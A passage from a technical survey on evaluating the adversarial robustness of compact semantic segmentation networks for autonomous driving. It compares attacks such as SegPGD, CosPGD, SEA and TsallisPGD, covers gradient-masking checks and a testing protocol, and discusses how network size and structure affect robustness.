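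SegPGD treats a pixel that is barely correct the same as one that is 99% certain. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced the two groups with a continuous weight:

L = Σ cos(pᵢ, yᵢ) · Lᵢ

where pᵢ is the list of class probabilities at pixel i, and yᵢ is the label written as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The cosine measures how closely the two lists agree. With three classes and probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the weight is 0.98 if the first class is correct. If the network instead gives the correct class 0.05 and a wrong one 0.90, the weight is about 0.06.

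Agnihotri and colleagues compared the attacks on DeepLabV3 using PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. After 100 steps, mIoU was 6.79% under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost zero under CosPGD. Under SegPGD, PSPNet appeared more robust than DeepLabV3 after three steps, but less robust from five steps on. CosPGD showed PSPNet to be less robust from the start.

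### Setting steps and restarts

The number of steps can also change the ranking of hardened networks. Gu and colleagues hardened several PSPNets by adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images so that the network learns to resist them. They then attacked the networks with plain PGD on Cityscapes. The first column gives the attack that produced the training images:

| Training attack | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
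|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.3% | 28.8% | 17.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.0% | 33.5% | 25.2% | 19.2% | 13.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.9% | 26.0% | 24.8% | 23.9% | 22.8% |

The last network ranks lowest after 10 attack steps but clearly highest after 100. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* uses 20 steps because that is considered enough for comparing networks, but the top two networks here swap places after step 20. It is sensible to add steps until the score stops falling, though a flat curve only means that more steps no longer strengthen that particular attack.

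Restarts are a poor use of computing time when attacking segmentation networks. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, found that attacks sometimes got stuck, whatever the loss. They started the attack with a budget larger than ε and then reduced it, running 90 steps at 2ε, 90 at 1.5ε and 120 at ε. This beat both 300 steps at a constant budget and three restarts of 100 steps in almost every case. They also used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

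### Combining attacks

Croce and colleagues combined three losses in their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between prediction and label whose gradient approaches zero on confidently misclassified pixels. The second is cross-entropy computed only on pixels the network still classifies correctly. The third uses the same pixels but divides each one's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that "pedestrian" counts as much as "road".

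The last loss targets mIoU. A class's IoU can never exceed TP / (TP + FN), the share of the class's pixels that the network gets right, because false positives only lower IoU. Lowering that share for every class must therefore lower mIoU too.

SEA runs 300 steps with each loss and keeps the most damaging result. For pixel accuracy, the tester can choose the worst result for each image. mIoU pools the counts from all images, so Croce and colleagues start with the strongest single attack, go through the images in random order, and switch an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. Five to ten rounds are usually enough.

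A hardened UPerNet, a large segmentation network, scored 75.9% on clean PASCAL VOC images. At a perturbation size of 12/255, CosPGD lowered the score to 26.4%, SegPGD to 15.8% and SEA to 5.5%. SEA used three times as many steps as the two older attacks, but its class-balanced loss alone lowered the score to 6.7% in 300 steps, the same number they used.

Some of that gap came from how the attacks searched rather than from their losses, and comparing losses means little unless the rest of the attack is the same. When Matyasko and colleagues later gave every loss the same adaptive steps and shrinking budget, CosPGD left 12.6% instead of 26.4% on what appears to be the same network.

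Their own attack, TsallisPGD, uses a loss with an adjustable parameter q:

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For other values, its gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by p^(1−q), so the gradient on a pixel's correct-class score has magnitude p^(1−q) · (1 − p). This is largest at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2 and 0.5 for q = 0. TsallisPGD raises q from −2 to 1 over 300 steps, so it first puts the most weight on pixels that the network labels correctly and fairly confidently, and ends as a plain cross-entropy attack.

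Matyasko and colleagues ranked the six attacks in 21 combinations of network, dataset and budget. TsallisPGD had an average rank of 1.38 by pixel accuracy and 1.57 by mIoU, and the runners-up had 2.43 and 2.57. But on Cityscapes it never had the lowest mIoU outright. Against a hardened PSPNet at 0.5/255, it left an mIoU of 14.1%, slightly more than masked cross-entropy (13.9%) and CosPGD (14.0%). Combining attacks helped more. In a separate comparison on the same network, the best constant value of TsallisPGD's parameter q left 14.7%, while keeping the worst result from several constant values left 12.4%.

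Gu et al., Croce et al. and Matyasko et al. all tested large networks. Their attacks don't depend on network size, but the best settings may differ for PIDNet or BiSeNet, so the tester has to find them.

### What harder tests did to "robust" networks

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) re-tested 22 adversarially trained networks, including several that earlier papers had reported as robust. They ran ten attacks at 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each image.

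Every network trained on an even mix of perturbed and clean images fell to almost zero under attack. One was a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT. Gu and colleagues had measured 24.4% for its published weights on Cityscapes with 10 steps of PGD and 13.0% with 100. Halmosi and colleagues, who processed the images somewhat differently, got 0.01%. Networks trained only on perturbed images did better under attack, but the PSPNets and DeepLabV3s among them lost much of their accuracy on clean images. The best such PSPNet kept 20.3% under attack on Cityscapes but scored only 31.2% on clean images, less than half the score of an ordinary PSPNet. Two UPerNets from Croce and colleagues, whose training started from an already hardened backbone, lost less than two points of clean mIoU on PASCAL VOC.

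No single attack was best on every network. On a DeepLabV3 trained with DDC-AT, an older attack called DAG lowered the score only from 49.6% to 45.3%, so testing with DAG alone would have made the network look nearly immune. Tripling DAG's step size brought the score down to 20.8%. One of Halmosi and colleagues' own attacks, which minimizes the cosine similarity between the prediction and the label, lowered it to 0.6%.

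They also found that the usual mIoU, which pools the pixels of all images, can hide the loss of small objects. The alternative is to compute IoU for each image and then average. Suppose a network perfectly segments a nearby pedestrian of 20,000 pixels in one image and a distant pedestrian of 500 in another, and an attack then erases only the distant one from the prediction. The pooled IoU for pedestrians is 20,000/20,500, or 0.98, while the image-wise average is 0.50.

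On PASCAL VOC, the smaller of the two UPerNets from Croce and colleagues fell from 72.1% to 32.8% by the pooled score, but from 74.1% to 13.2% by the image-wise score. The image-wise score fell further because small birds disappeared completely from the predicted labels, while much of a large bird remained.

For a vehicle, this is a serious weakness. A pedestrian 100 pixels tall and 35 wide covers at most 0.17% of a Cityscapes frame, yet distant pedestrians are the ones the car still has room to brake for. Debris is worse because it is usually small and has no scored class. If the network labels a crate as road, the Cityscapes score doesn't change. To test for this, someone has to collect images with outlined debris and measure how much of it the attack makes the network label as road.

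The evidence on small objects comes from everyday photographs, not street scenes. On Cityscapes, the hardened PSPNet that scored 20.3% on the pooled measure scored 22.7% on the image-wise one, slightly reversing the gap. This doesn't show that the network segments distant pedestrians well under attack, because a street image often contains several pedestrians and the nearest supplies most of the pedestrian pixels. Scoring objects separately by size would settle the question.

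### Absolute and relative scores

Imagine two compact networks under the same attack:

| | Clean mIoU | mIoU under attack | Points lost | IoU ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Network B | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The IoU ratio is the score under attack divided by the clean score. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues, 2021) calls it Q and uses it to measure attacks on networks including ICNet. B is more robust by this ratio, but A labels the scene better both with and without the attack. A is therefore the better choice for a vehicle, unless B does better on the classes that matter most.

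The ratio of attacked to clean score is useful instead for studying how much of its performance a design retains when clean scores differ. It can mislead badly on its own. A baseline that ignores the image has a perfect ratio of 1, although it scores only about 10% on Cityscapes. The PSPNet that fell from 31.2% to 20.3% has a ratio of 0.65, which is better than either imaginary network's, but it is useless for driving. A report should therefore give both scores, from which readers can calculate the ratio.

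### Checking for gradient masking

Some networks contain steps that make gradients useless. Rounding, for example, has a zero gradient almost everywhere because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when running the network forward and ignoring it when computing the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed this and related techniques in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and the other partly.

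The first five warning signs below come from Athalye and colleagues, and the others from the segmentation results above:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one, as FGSM did to ICNet at 8/255.
- A transfer attack, or an attack that uses no gradients, does more damage than a white-box attack.
- The network still scores well when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random noise within the budget causes errors that the gradient attack failed to find.
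- A much larger budget doesn't lower the score.
- The score is still falling when the attack runs out of steps.
- The budget is so large that every network scores near zero.
- Two reasonable attacks rank the networks differently.

A warning sign does not prove gradient masking. ICNet's gradients are probably fine, since the iterative attack worked as expected at smaller budgets. More likely, the attack was poorly tuned for 8/255. Whatever the cause, the tester should improve the attack before trusting the score.

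*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a classifier that passed all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks. Its accuracy was 76.8% after one step of PGD, 44.8% after 40 steps, and 70.1% under a transfer attack. Raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 lowered accuracy to 26.6%, 14.7% and 8.1%, and an unlimited budget lowered it to zero. For each image still classified correctly after PGD, 100,000 random perturbations produced no errors. This last check would be slow for segmentation, taking about 17 minutes per image even at 100 frames per second.

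Passing the checks is weak evidence. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence shows none of the five signs, but an attack that averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise still broke it. Including an attack that doesn't need gradients therefore helps. AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for classifiers, has one (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*). SEA does not, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that it may overestimate the robustness of networks that mask their gradients.

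### A minimal protocol for a compact network

Compact networks are cheap to attack. Running SEA on the 500 Cityscapes validation images takes 450,000 steps per budget. A desktop graphics card that manages 20 steps per second would finish in a little over six hours. A reasonable minimum is:

1. Before the first run, fix the budgets at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and give the attacker full knowledge of the weights.
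2. Attack the network as the vehicle will run it, with the same image size, resizing and number format. If it rounds values, use a substitute gradient for the rounding.
3. Run FGSM and PGD as a baseline, then SEA, then CosPGD or TsallisPGD with the same shrinking budget. Keep the most damaging result for each image.
4. Double the number of steps on 50 images. If mIoU falls by more than a point, use the larger number throughout and double it again.
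5. Add a targeted attack that tries to turn pedestrians into road.
6. Run a transfer attack from a public network with the same backbone, plus one attack that uses no gradients, and go through the warning signs.
7. At every budget, report clean and attacked mIoU, the IoU of each class, and the share of pedestrians that the network misses, grouped by their size in the image.

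## Choosing a size: whether fewer parameters mean more fragility

Many compact networks come in several sizes. PIDNet has three, and backbones such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet come in a range of widths (numbers of channels per layer). Developers must choose a size before they can test the trained network against attacks, so a reliable rule linking size to robustness would help them. Later comparisons of segmentation networks found hardly any link, although earlier experiments on image classifiers had suggested that smaller networks are more fragile.

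### Widening a single design

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) varied the width of Inception v3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They multiplied the number of channels in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The number of weights in a convolution grows with the product of its input and output channels, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters. Inception v3 has about 24 million parameters, so the range ran from about 6 million, the size of the small BiSeNet, to nearly 100 million. At each width they trained one network on clean images and another with adversarial training. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy.

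With adversarial training, this ratio rose steadily with width. At double width, it approached 1 against single-step attacks. Without adversarial training, the ratio was highest at a middle width. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the widest networks had begun to overfit.

Most of the gain from width was against single-step attacks, which makes it less impressive. Adversarial training with single-step perturbations raised the standard network's accuracy under such an attack from 27.2% to 74.0% at 4/255. Five steps of an iterative attack cut that network's accuracy to 7.5%, barely above the 5.5% of a network without adversarial training. Extra width still tended to help against iterative attacks, with exceptions, but no network came close to a ratio of 1.

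Kurakin and colleagues also added two blocks of layers to the network and concluded that the deeper network benefited more from adversarial training. Their figures only partly support this. At 2/255, the extra depth raised accuracy under a single-step attack by 2.7 points without adversarial training and by 1.9 points with it. Adversarial training did reduce clean accuracy slightly less in the deeper network, by 0.6 points instead of 0.8.

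Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD, a much stronger attack. They began with a tiny network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It had 2 filters (output channels) in its first convolution, 4 in its second, and 64 units in a fully connected layer. They then repeatedly doubled all three numbers. The perturbation budget was 0.3 of the pixel range, or about 77/255, which would be far too large for a street scene but leaves a black-and-white digit readable.

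The smallest networks could learn to classify digits from clean images, but when trained against PGD, they gave every image the same label. An attack can't change a constant output, and these networks had too little capacity to learn anything better. A network 16 times as wide in every layer reached 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

Mądry and colleagues illustrate why robustness requires capacity by treating each training image as a point on a plane and the class boundary as a line that separates the points. The perturbation budget turns every point into a small square, and the whole square must lie on the correct side of the boundary. A straight line that separates the points may cut through several squares. Avoiding them all takes a boundary with more bends, which a network needs more parameters to represent.

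Their second experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They made a ResNet ten times as wide, which gives it roughly a hundred times as many weights. The loss on perturbed training images fell as capacity grew. After training with seven-step PGD, the wide network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. After ordinary training it scored 95.2% on clean images, so even at that size PGD training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

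Greater width also helped against single-step attacks when Mądry and colleagues trained networks only on clean images. This differs somewhat from the ImageNet result, where a middle width was best, probably because they started from far smaller networks, which may never have become wide enough for extra width to hurt.

Both experiments tested image classifiers and compared a design with wider versions of itself. A developer choosing between ENet and a large segmentation network is comparing designs that differ in much more than width.

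### ENet and ICNet against much larger networks

Arnab and colleagues compared the robustness of networks of different sizes on Cityscapes. The largest, Dilated-Net, uses the older VGG backbone, and its parameters take up 512.6 MB as 32-bit numbers, 341 times as much as ENet's 1.5 MB and 17 times ICNet's 30.1 MB. They concluded that attacks affected all three similarly. Dilated-Net was more robust than both compact networks only under single-step attacks at 4/255 or more.

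The table below gives the mIoU under attack, with the IoU ratio in brackets. It includes PSPNet, which is about half the size of Dilated-Net. Both attacks are untargeted.

| Network | Size | Clean | One step, 2/255 | Iterative, 2/255 | One step, 4/255 | Iterative, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENet | 1.5 MB | 53.4% | 24.0% (0.45) | 14.2% (0.27) | 13.2% (0.25) | 9.3% (0.17) |
| ICNet | 30.1 MB | 56.5% | 28.5% (0.50) | 22.4% (0.40) | 16.8% (0.30) | 13.6% (0.24) |
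| PSPNet | 260.2 MB | 74.4% | 46.0% (0.62) | 25.4% (0.34) | 36.3% (0.49) | 16.4% (0.22) |
| Dilated-Net | 512.6 MB | 62.3% | 26.0% (0.42) | 18.1% (0.29) | 20.8% (0.33) | 9.6% (0.15) |

Dilated-Net's one advantage over ICNet, under the single-step attack at 4/255, disappears when the attack takes five steps. ICNet then scores 4 points higher.

The case for ENet is weaker. It has the lowest mIoU in every column. At a budget of 1/255, the iterative attack left it with 42% of its clean score, compared with 50% for Dilated-Net. Under an iterative attack that pushes each pixel towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, the figures were 36% and 52%. ENet is therefore somewhat more fragile than Dilated-Net at small budgets, though the gap is modest given that ENet has 341 times fewer parameters.

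One reason to be careful with these numbers is that the iterative attacks were short. They took two steps at 1/255, three at 2/255 and five at 4/255, with each step changing a pixel value by 1. At 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 they took a single step, so the untargeted version was FGSM. At 0.5/255 this left PSPNet with 52.9%, whereas recent attacks with 300 steps have reduced another PSPNet to 0.1% at the same budget. Extra steps can also change which network looks more robust.

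The targeted iterative attack also often did less damage than a single untargeted step. At 16/255, FGSM left PSPNet with 2.8%, while 20 steps of the targeted attack left 11.5%. Arnab and colleagues suspect that something about Cityscapes makes networks unusually sensitive to single-step attacks. A more likely explanation is that a targeted attack is poor at finding the worst case. Their main chart of robustness against size uses only these two attacks.

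The IoU ratio makes ICNet in particular look more robust than it is. Arnab and colleagues halved the height and width of all images because some networks needed too much memory to process them at full size. This suited ENet, which was trained on half-size images, but it lowered ICNet's clean score from 67.2% to 56.5%, which raises its ratio. At 2/255 under the iterative attack, ICNet has a higher ratio than PSPNet (0.40 against 0.34), but PSPNet still labels the scene slightly more accurately.

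None of these networks is usable at a perturbation of 4/255. Under the iterative attack, ENet and Dilated-Net both score below 10%, about the same as a baseline that ignores the image.

The factor of 341 is also less meaningful than it looks. About 103 million of Dilated-Net's roughly 130 million parameters are in one layer inherited from the VGG classifier, with a 7 × 7 kernel, 512 input channels and 4,096 output channels. This layer uses a lot of memory, but there is no particular reason to expect it to make the labels stable.

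A comparison of two larger networks gives clearer evidence that parameter count is a poor guide to robustness. Arnab and colleagues put the same segmentation design, FCN8s, on two backbones and tested both on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. The VGG version is 513.0 MB and the ResNet-101 version only 162.9 MB. They score almost the same on clean images (68.7% and 68.8%), so the ratio can't distort the comparison. Under the iterative attack, the smaller network scored higher at every whole-number budget, for example 31.0% against 25.8% at 2/255. ResNet's residual connections may be responsible.

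### Comparing many networks at once

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, with 0.5 to 144 million parameters, in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* They measured robustness as the size of the smallest perturbation they could find that made a network choose a particular wrong class, rather than fixing a perturbation budget in advance.

They concluded that architecture matters more than size, because networks of the same family were about equally robust whatever their depth. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, it took a slightly larger maximum change to a pixel value to fool the deeper versions.

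The paper's example, though, fits the idea that small networks are fragile just as well as the idea that architecture matters. AlexNet, from 2012, has 60 million parameters and was the most robust network. One of the MobileNets, which has 1.4 million parameters and uses depthwise-separable convolutions, was among the most vulnerable. The two have similar clean accuracy (56.9% and 59.1%), so something other than accuracy affects robustness.

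More accurate networks were generally less robust. Su and colleagues fitted a line through the six networks that no other network beat on both accuracy and robustness. Along this line, halving the classification error lowers the perturbation needed to fool the network by about 0.02 of the pixel range, or 5/255. By their parameter counts, these six networks are also the largest of the 18, with at least 56 million parameters each, while the other twelve have at most 45 million.

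At a given accuracy, the largest networks were the most robust, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to size. Three of the six networks on the frontier are AlexNet and two versions of VGG, which share a plain design with very large fully connected layers. The frontier also favours large networks, because it includes the most accurate network by definition and large networks tend to be accurate. Still, the result suggests that claims that size is irrelevant are too strong, at least for classifiers.

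Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested newer classifiers, including families used on embedded hardware. They ran four widths each of ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2, along with ResNet, VGG, RepVGG and YOLOv8 networks, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Like Arnab and colleagues, they divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. Larger networks tended to be more robust than smaller ones of the same family, but the effect was sometimes marginal and some families didn't show it. Across families, they found little correlation between size and robustness.

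They propose a different measure of complexity, effective dimensionality, which estimates how many directions in the space of parameters the data actually pin down:

N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

Each λᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves when the parameters move in one direction, and z is a positive constant. A sharply curved direction adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a flat one adds almost nothing. With z = 1 and curvatures of 9, 1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.90 + 0.50 + 0.09 = 1.49, so this three-parameter model has an effective dimensionality of about 1.5.

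Networks with lower effective dimensionality were generally more robust. Within a family, larger networks usually had lower effective dimensionality than smaller ones, which may explain why they were more robust. Adversarial training also lowered effective dimensionality. Across adversarially trained networks, a decrease of 10 in effective dimensionality was associated with an increase of about 5.5 percentage points in the share of clean accuracy that survived the attack.

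This is a correlation with some clear outliers, including ResNet on ImageNet. It is also of limited use for choosing a size in advance, because Khachaturov and Mullins compute the measure from the trained network. A developer who already has a trained network can test its robustness directly by attacking it.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found that, across 76 segmentation networks, parameter count had a moderate correlation with clean accuracy and a weaker one with accuracy under attack. It concludes that architecture matters more than size.

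Its evidence on this point is more limited than the number of networks suggests, because nearly all of them fail at 8/255. The weak link between size and fragility may be partly a result of choosing such a large perturbation budget.

Mask2Former is the main example of a smaller network beating a larger one, since it kept more accuracy than InternImage with far fewer parameters. The appendix, however, concludes that Mask2Former is merely harder to attack. SegPGD and CosPGD need a separate loss for each pixel, which Mask2Former doesn't provide, so the benchmark attacked it only with plain PGD. In a further test on ADE20K, a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, 40 steps of PGD at 2/255 left Mask2Former with 0.35% mIoU, while SegFormer with the second-smallest of its six backbones kept 3.8%.

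The benchmark also ran attacks that limit the total size of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squared changes). These attacks left more accuracy to compare. SegFormer and InternImage retained some accuracy, but only with large backbones. This agrees with the classifier results, where larger models were more robust than smaller ones in the same family.

None of this tests the usual real-time designs, because the benchmark leaves out ENet, ICNet, BiSeNet, DDRNet and PIDNet. Its smallest backbones are MiT-B0, the smallest of SegFormer's six, and ResNet-18, which it pairs with the large-network designs PSPNet, DeepLabV3 and DeepLabV3+. The ResNet-18 versions exist only for Cityscapes, so the main analysis of parameter count, which uses ADE20K, excludes them. SegFormer with MiT-B0 is small enough for some embedded boards, but results from one compact transformer are weak evidence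 about two-branch convolutional networks.

### The law of robustness

Theory also gives a reason to expect small networks to be fragile. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network with few parameters must have a large Lipschitz constant L if it fits noisy training data closely. L is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. A small L guarantees stability. If L is 2, for example, moving the input by 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.2.

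Leaving out logarithmic factors, the law is

L ≥ C · m · √(nd / p)

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of values in each input and p the number of parameters. C is a constant, and m is the amount by which the network's average squared error on the training data falls below the noise in the labels.

The proof is at heart a counting argument:

1. Some of the variation in the labels is pure noise. To get its training error below the noise level, a network has to reproduce part of that noise.
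2. Take any one function with Lipschitz constant L, fixed before anyone sees the labels. If L is small, the function barely varies over most inputs, so it is very unlikely to match the noise by luck. The probability is at most about exp(−ndm²/L²), ignoring constants.
3. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) functions that differ noticeably from each other.
4. For at least one of them to match the noise, p has to be at least about ndm²/L². Solving for L gives the law.

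Step 2 assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function that changes slowly must stay close to its average almost everywhere. Many idealised high-dimensional distributions have this property, but without it the guarantee is much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a bound of order √(n/p), which no longer depends on the input size. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers, too, need more parameters than it takes to fit the data.

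Cutting p by a factor of 341 raises the bound by a factor of √341, or about 18. The law doesn't imply that ENet is 18 times as steep as Dilated-Net, and Arnab and colleagues measured no such difference.

The law gives only a lower bound on L. If the bound were 1 for the large network and 18 for the small one, both could still have an L of 100. More parameters make a smooth fit possible, but ordinary training optimizes for correct labels, not smoothness.

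**The law applies only to networks that fit their training data below the noise level.** ENet, with 0.37 million parameters, may never fit its data that closely, and if it doesn't, the law places no limit on its robustness. A network of any size that gives every image the same output has a Lipschitz constant L of zero, like the collapsed digit classifiers of Mądry and colleagues.

**Both networks are far too small for the law to guarantee smoothness.** The square root falls to 1 only when p reaches nd. Cityscapes has 2,975 training images with 6.3 million values each, so p would have to be about 19 billion parameters. Dilated-Net has less than 1% of that. Street scenes vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so the real requirement is probably much lower, but nobody knows by how much. Under the weaker bound, √(n/p) is already below 1 for ENet, so we can learn almost nothing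 about either network from the law.

The number of images is also a problem. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) states a version with explicit constants, which requires nm² to be at least 4,096 · log(16/δ), where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, m is at most 1, so at δ = 5% the theorem requires at least about 23,600 independent examples, eight times as many as Cityscapes provides. Counting pixels instead of images would give billions of examples, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

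Finally, L measures the steepest slope anywhere, for a single output number. Whether a perturbation changes a pixel's label from pedestrian to road depends on the slope near that image and on how far the pedestrian score was ahead before the perturbation. The law is a good argument that small networks can't be both smooth and a perfect fit, but it isn't enough to rank two particular networks by robustness.

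### What stays the same when the size changes

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different comparisons as one.

Among networks with the same design and ordinary training, larger versions are usually a little more robust, though there are exceptions such as Inception v3, where a middle width did best. There is very little evidence for compact segmentation networks. The patches that Shekhar and colleagues trained on the three PIDNets did the most damage to the medium-sized one, so they show no trend with size. However, this test used patches rather than perturbations of the whole image, and the PIDNet scores are doubtful. Still, a developer who needs the speed of PIDNet-S has no strong reason to think that PIDNet-L would be much more stable.

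Parameter count is a poor guide to robustness when networks also differ in design. ICNet was about as robust as a network 17 times its size, and PSPNet was more robust than one twice its size. Shrinking a network may still make it less robust, since ENet did worse at small budgets and MobileNet, another very small network, was also vulnerable. But a white-box test of the actual candidates takes only hours, so it makes little sense to rule out a compact network because of its parameter count.

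Network size matters most under adversarial training. In experiments on digits, small photographs and ImageNet, larger networks did better, and the smallest failed completely. These experiments don't establish how large a network must be to avoid that failure on street scenes, so one with 6 million parameters may be more than large enough or already too small.

The choice of size therefore depends on how the developer plans to train. With ordinary training, the developer can reasonably shortlist networks by speed and clean accuracy, then test them all against attacks. For adversarial training, the developer should start with the largest version that meets the frame rate and try the training on it before committing to a smaller one, because a network that only just fits the clean data is unlikely to have the capacity to fit the perturbed images as well.

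## Choosing a structure: how compact designs fail differently

Parameter count poorly predicts how different designs will hold up under attack, so a developer comparing ICNet, BiSeNet, DDRNet and PIDNet has to look at their structure. Almost any part of a compact design could plausibly make it more or less robust, but evidence about a single part is hard to find because most researchers compare published networks that differ in backbone, layout and training all at once.

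### Residual links

A residual block outputs x + F(x), where F stands for the block's convolutions. If F multiplies a small change in its input by at most f, the block multiplies it by at most 1 + f. Ten blocks in a row can therefore enlarge a perturbation at most 2.6 times if f = 0.1, but up to 58 times if f = 0.5. Residual links can keep perturbations small only if training keeps f small. The links also carry every perturbation forward unchanged and give the attacker a clear gradient.

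Arnab and colleagues found that both DeepLab v2 and FCN8s were more robust with ResNet-101 than with VGG, which has no residual links. Under an iterative targeted attack at 8/255 on PASCAL VOC, FCN8s kept 26.4% of its clean score with ResNet-101 and 15.2% with VGG. ENet and ICNet also rely heavily on residual links, which may be why they did about as well as the VGG-based Dilated-Net. Arnab and colleagues cite a separate automated search for robust architectures that also favoured more of these links, but they do not determine the cause.

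Residual links may not be the cause of the difference between ResNet-101 and VGG, because ResNet-101 is also about six times as deep, has far fewer parameters and normalises its features after each convolution. This hardly matters when choosing a compact network, since nearly every candidate already has residual links.

### Several resolutions at once

DeepLab v2 runs the same weights on copies of the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of full size, then takes the most confident prediction at each pixel. Arnab and colleagues computed perturbations for one copy and tested them on the others, again with the iterative targeted attack at 8/255. The table gives the percentage of the clean score that remained:

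| Perturbation computed for | Tested at 50% | Tested at 75% | Tested at 100% | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| 75% | 92.0 | 17.9 | 79.0 | 90.2 |
| 100% | 96.9 | 89.9 | 15.5 | 91.9 |
| All three combined | 20.0 | 20.4 | 16.8 | 21.5 |

Perturbations made at half scale had no effect at full scale. But a perturbation computed through all three scales did almost as much damage at each scale as one made for that scale alone. Combining scales therefore gained only 4 to 6 points over a single scale against an attacker who knows the design. FCN8s, which was trained at one scale, behaved similarly when given several, so the effect comes from the networks' sensitivity to scale rather than from how DeepLab v2 was trained.

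Like DeepLab v2, ICNet processes the image at three sizes, but it merges their features instead of choosing between finished predictions. In DeepLab v2, two undamaged copies can override a damaged one. ICNet gets most of its accuracy from the quarter-size copy, so if a perturbation ruins that path, the other two may be able to correct little of the damage. However, a perturbation made at full size for another network may fade when ICNet shrinks the image.

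Both of these are guesses. Arnab and colleagues did measure ICNet's robustness to a white-box attack, whose gradient passes through all three paths, and ICNet kept about as much of its clean score as PSPNet did. A network with the cascade therefore still needs a white-box test. Random resizing during the attack would probably weaken whatever protection the cascade gives against transferred attacks. Attacking the quarter-size path alone and then running the whole network would show how much of the damage the other two paths can repair.

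### Early downsampling and aliasing

Compact networks shrink the image early, often by computing a convolution at every second position only (a stride of 2). Sampling too few positions causes aliasing, in which a fine pattern turns into a coarse one. Take a row of pixels that all have the value 120. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 adds and subtracts 4 in turn:

124, 116, 124, 116, 124, 116

The row still averages 120, and a person would see plain grey. A layer that keeps every second value outputs 124, 124, 124, so the whole row becomes brighter. Averaging each pair of neighbours before sampling would give 120, 120, 120.

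Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, built a two-dimensional version of this attack. Their toy strided layer measures horizontal changes in brightness. A fine pattern at 16/255, which they describe as invisible to a person, changed its output completely. With a stride of 2 in both directions, the layer discards three quarters of the positions, and the attacker can use them to hide the pattern.

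A real network could learn to blur its features before sampling them, but Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, found that aliasing still occurred in an image classifier capable of doing so.

Downsampling might also help against random noise, since averaging reduces it, but this benefit doesn't carry over to attacks. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that if the first layer smooths the image with a k × k kernel, the energy of the remaining random noise is at most C/k², where C is a constant. Doubling the kernel size therefore cuts this bound to a quarter. But if an attacker shifts every pixel under the kernel by ε in the same direction, the average also shifts by ε, regardless of the kernel size.

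Two experiments on small-image classifiers give conflicting evidence about how much aliasing matters. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) removed aliasing entirely from the downsampling steps. Their method splits each feature map into frequencies, discards those too high for the smaller map to represent, and converts the rest back. With ordinary training, a ResNet-18 variant's accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose only from 7.2% to 10.0%. They concluded that removing aliasing is not enough by itself.

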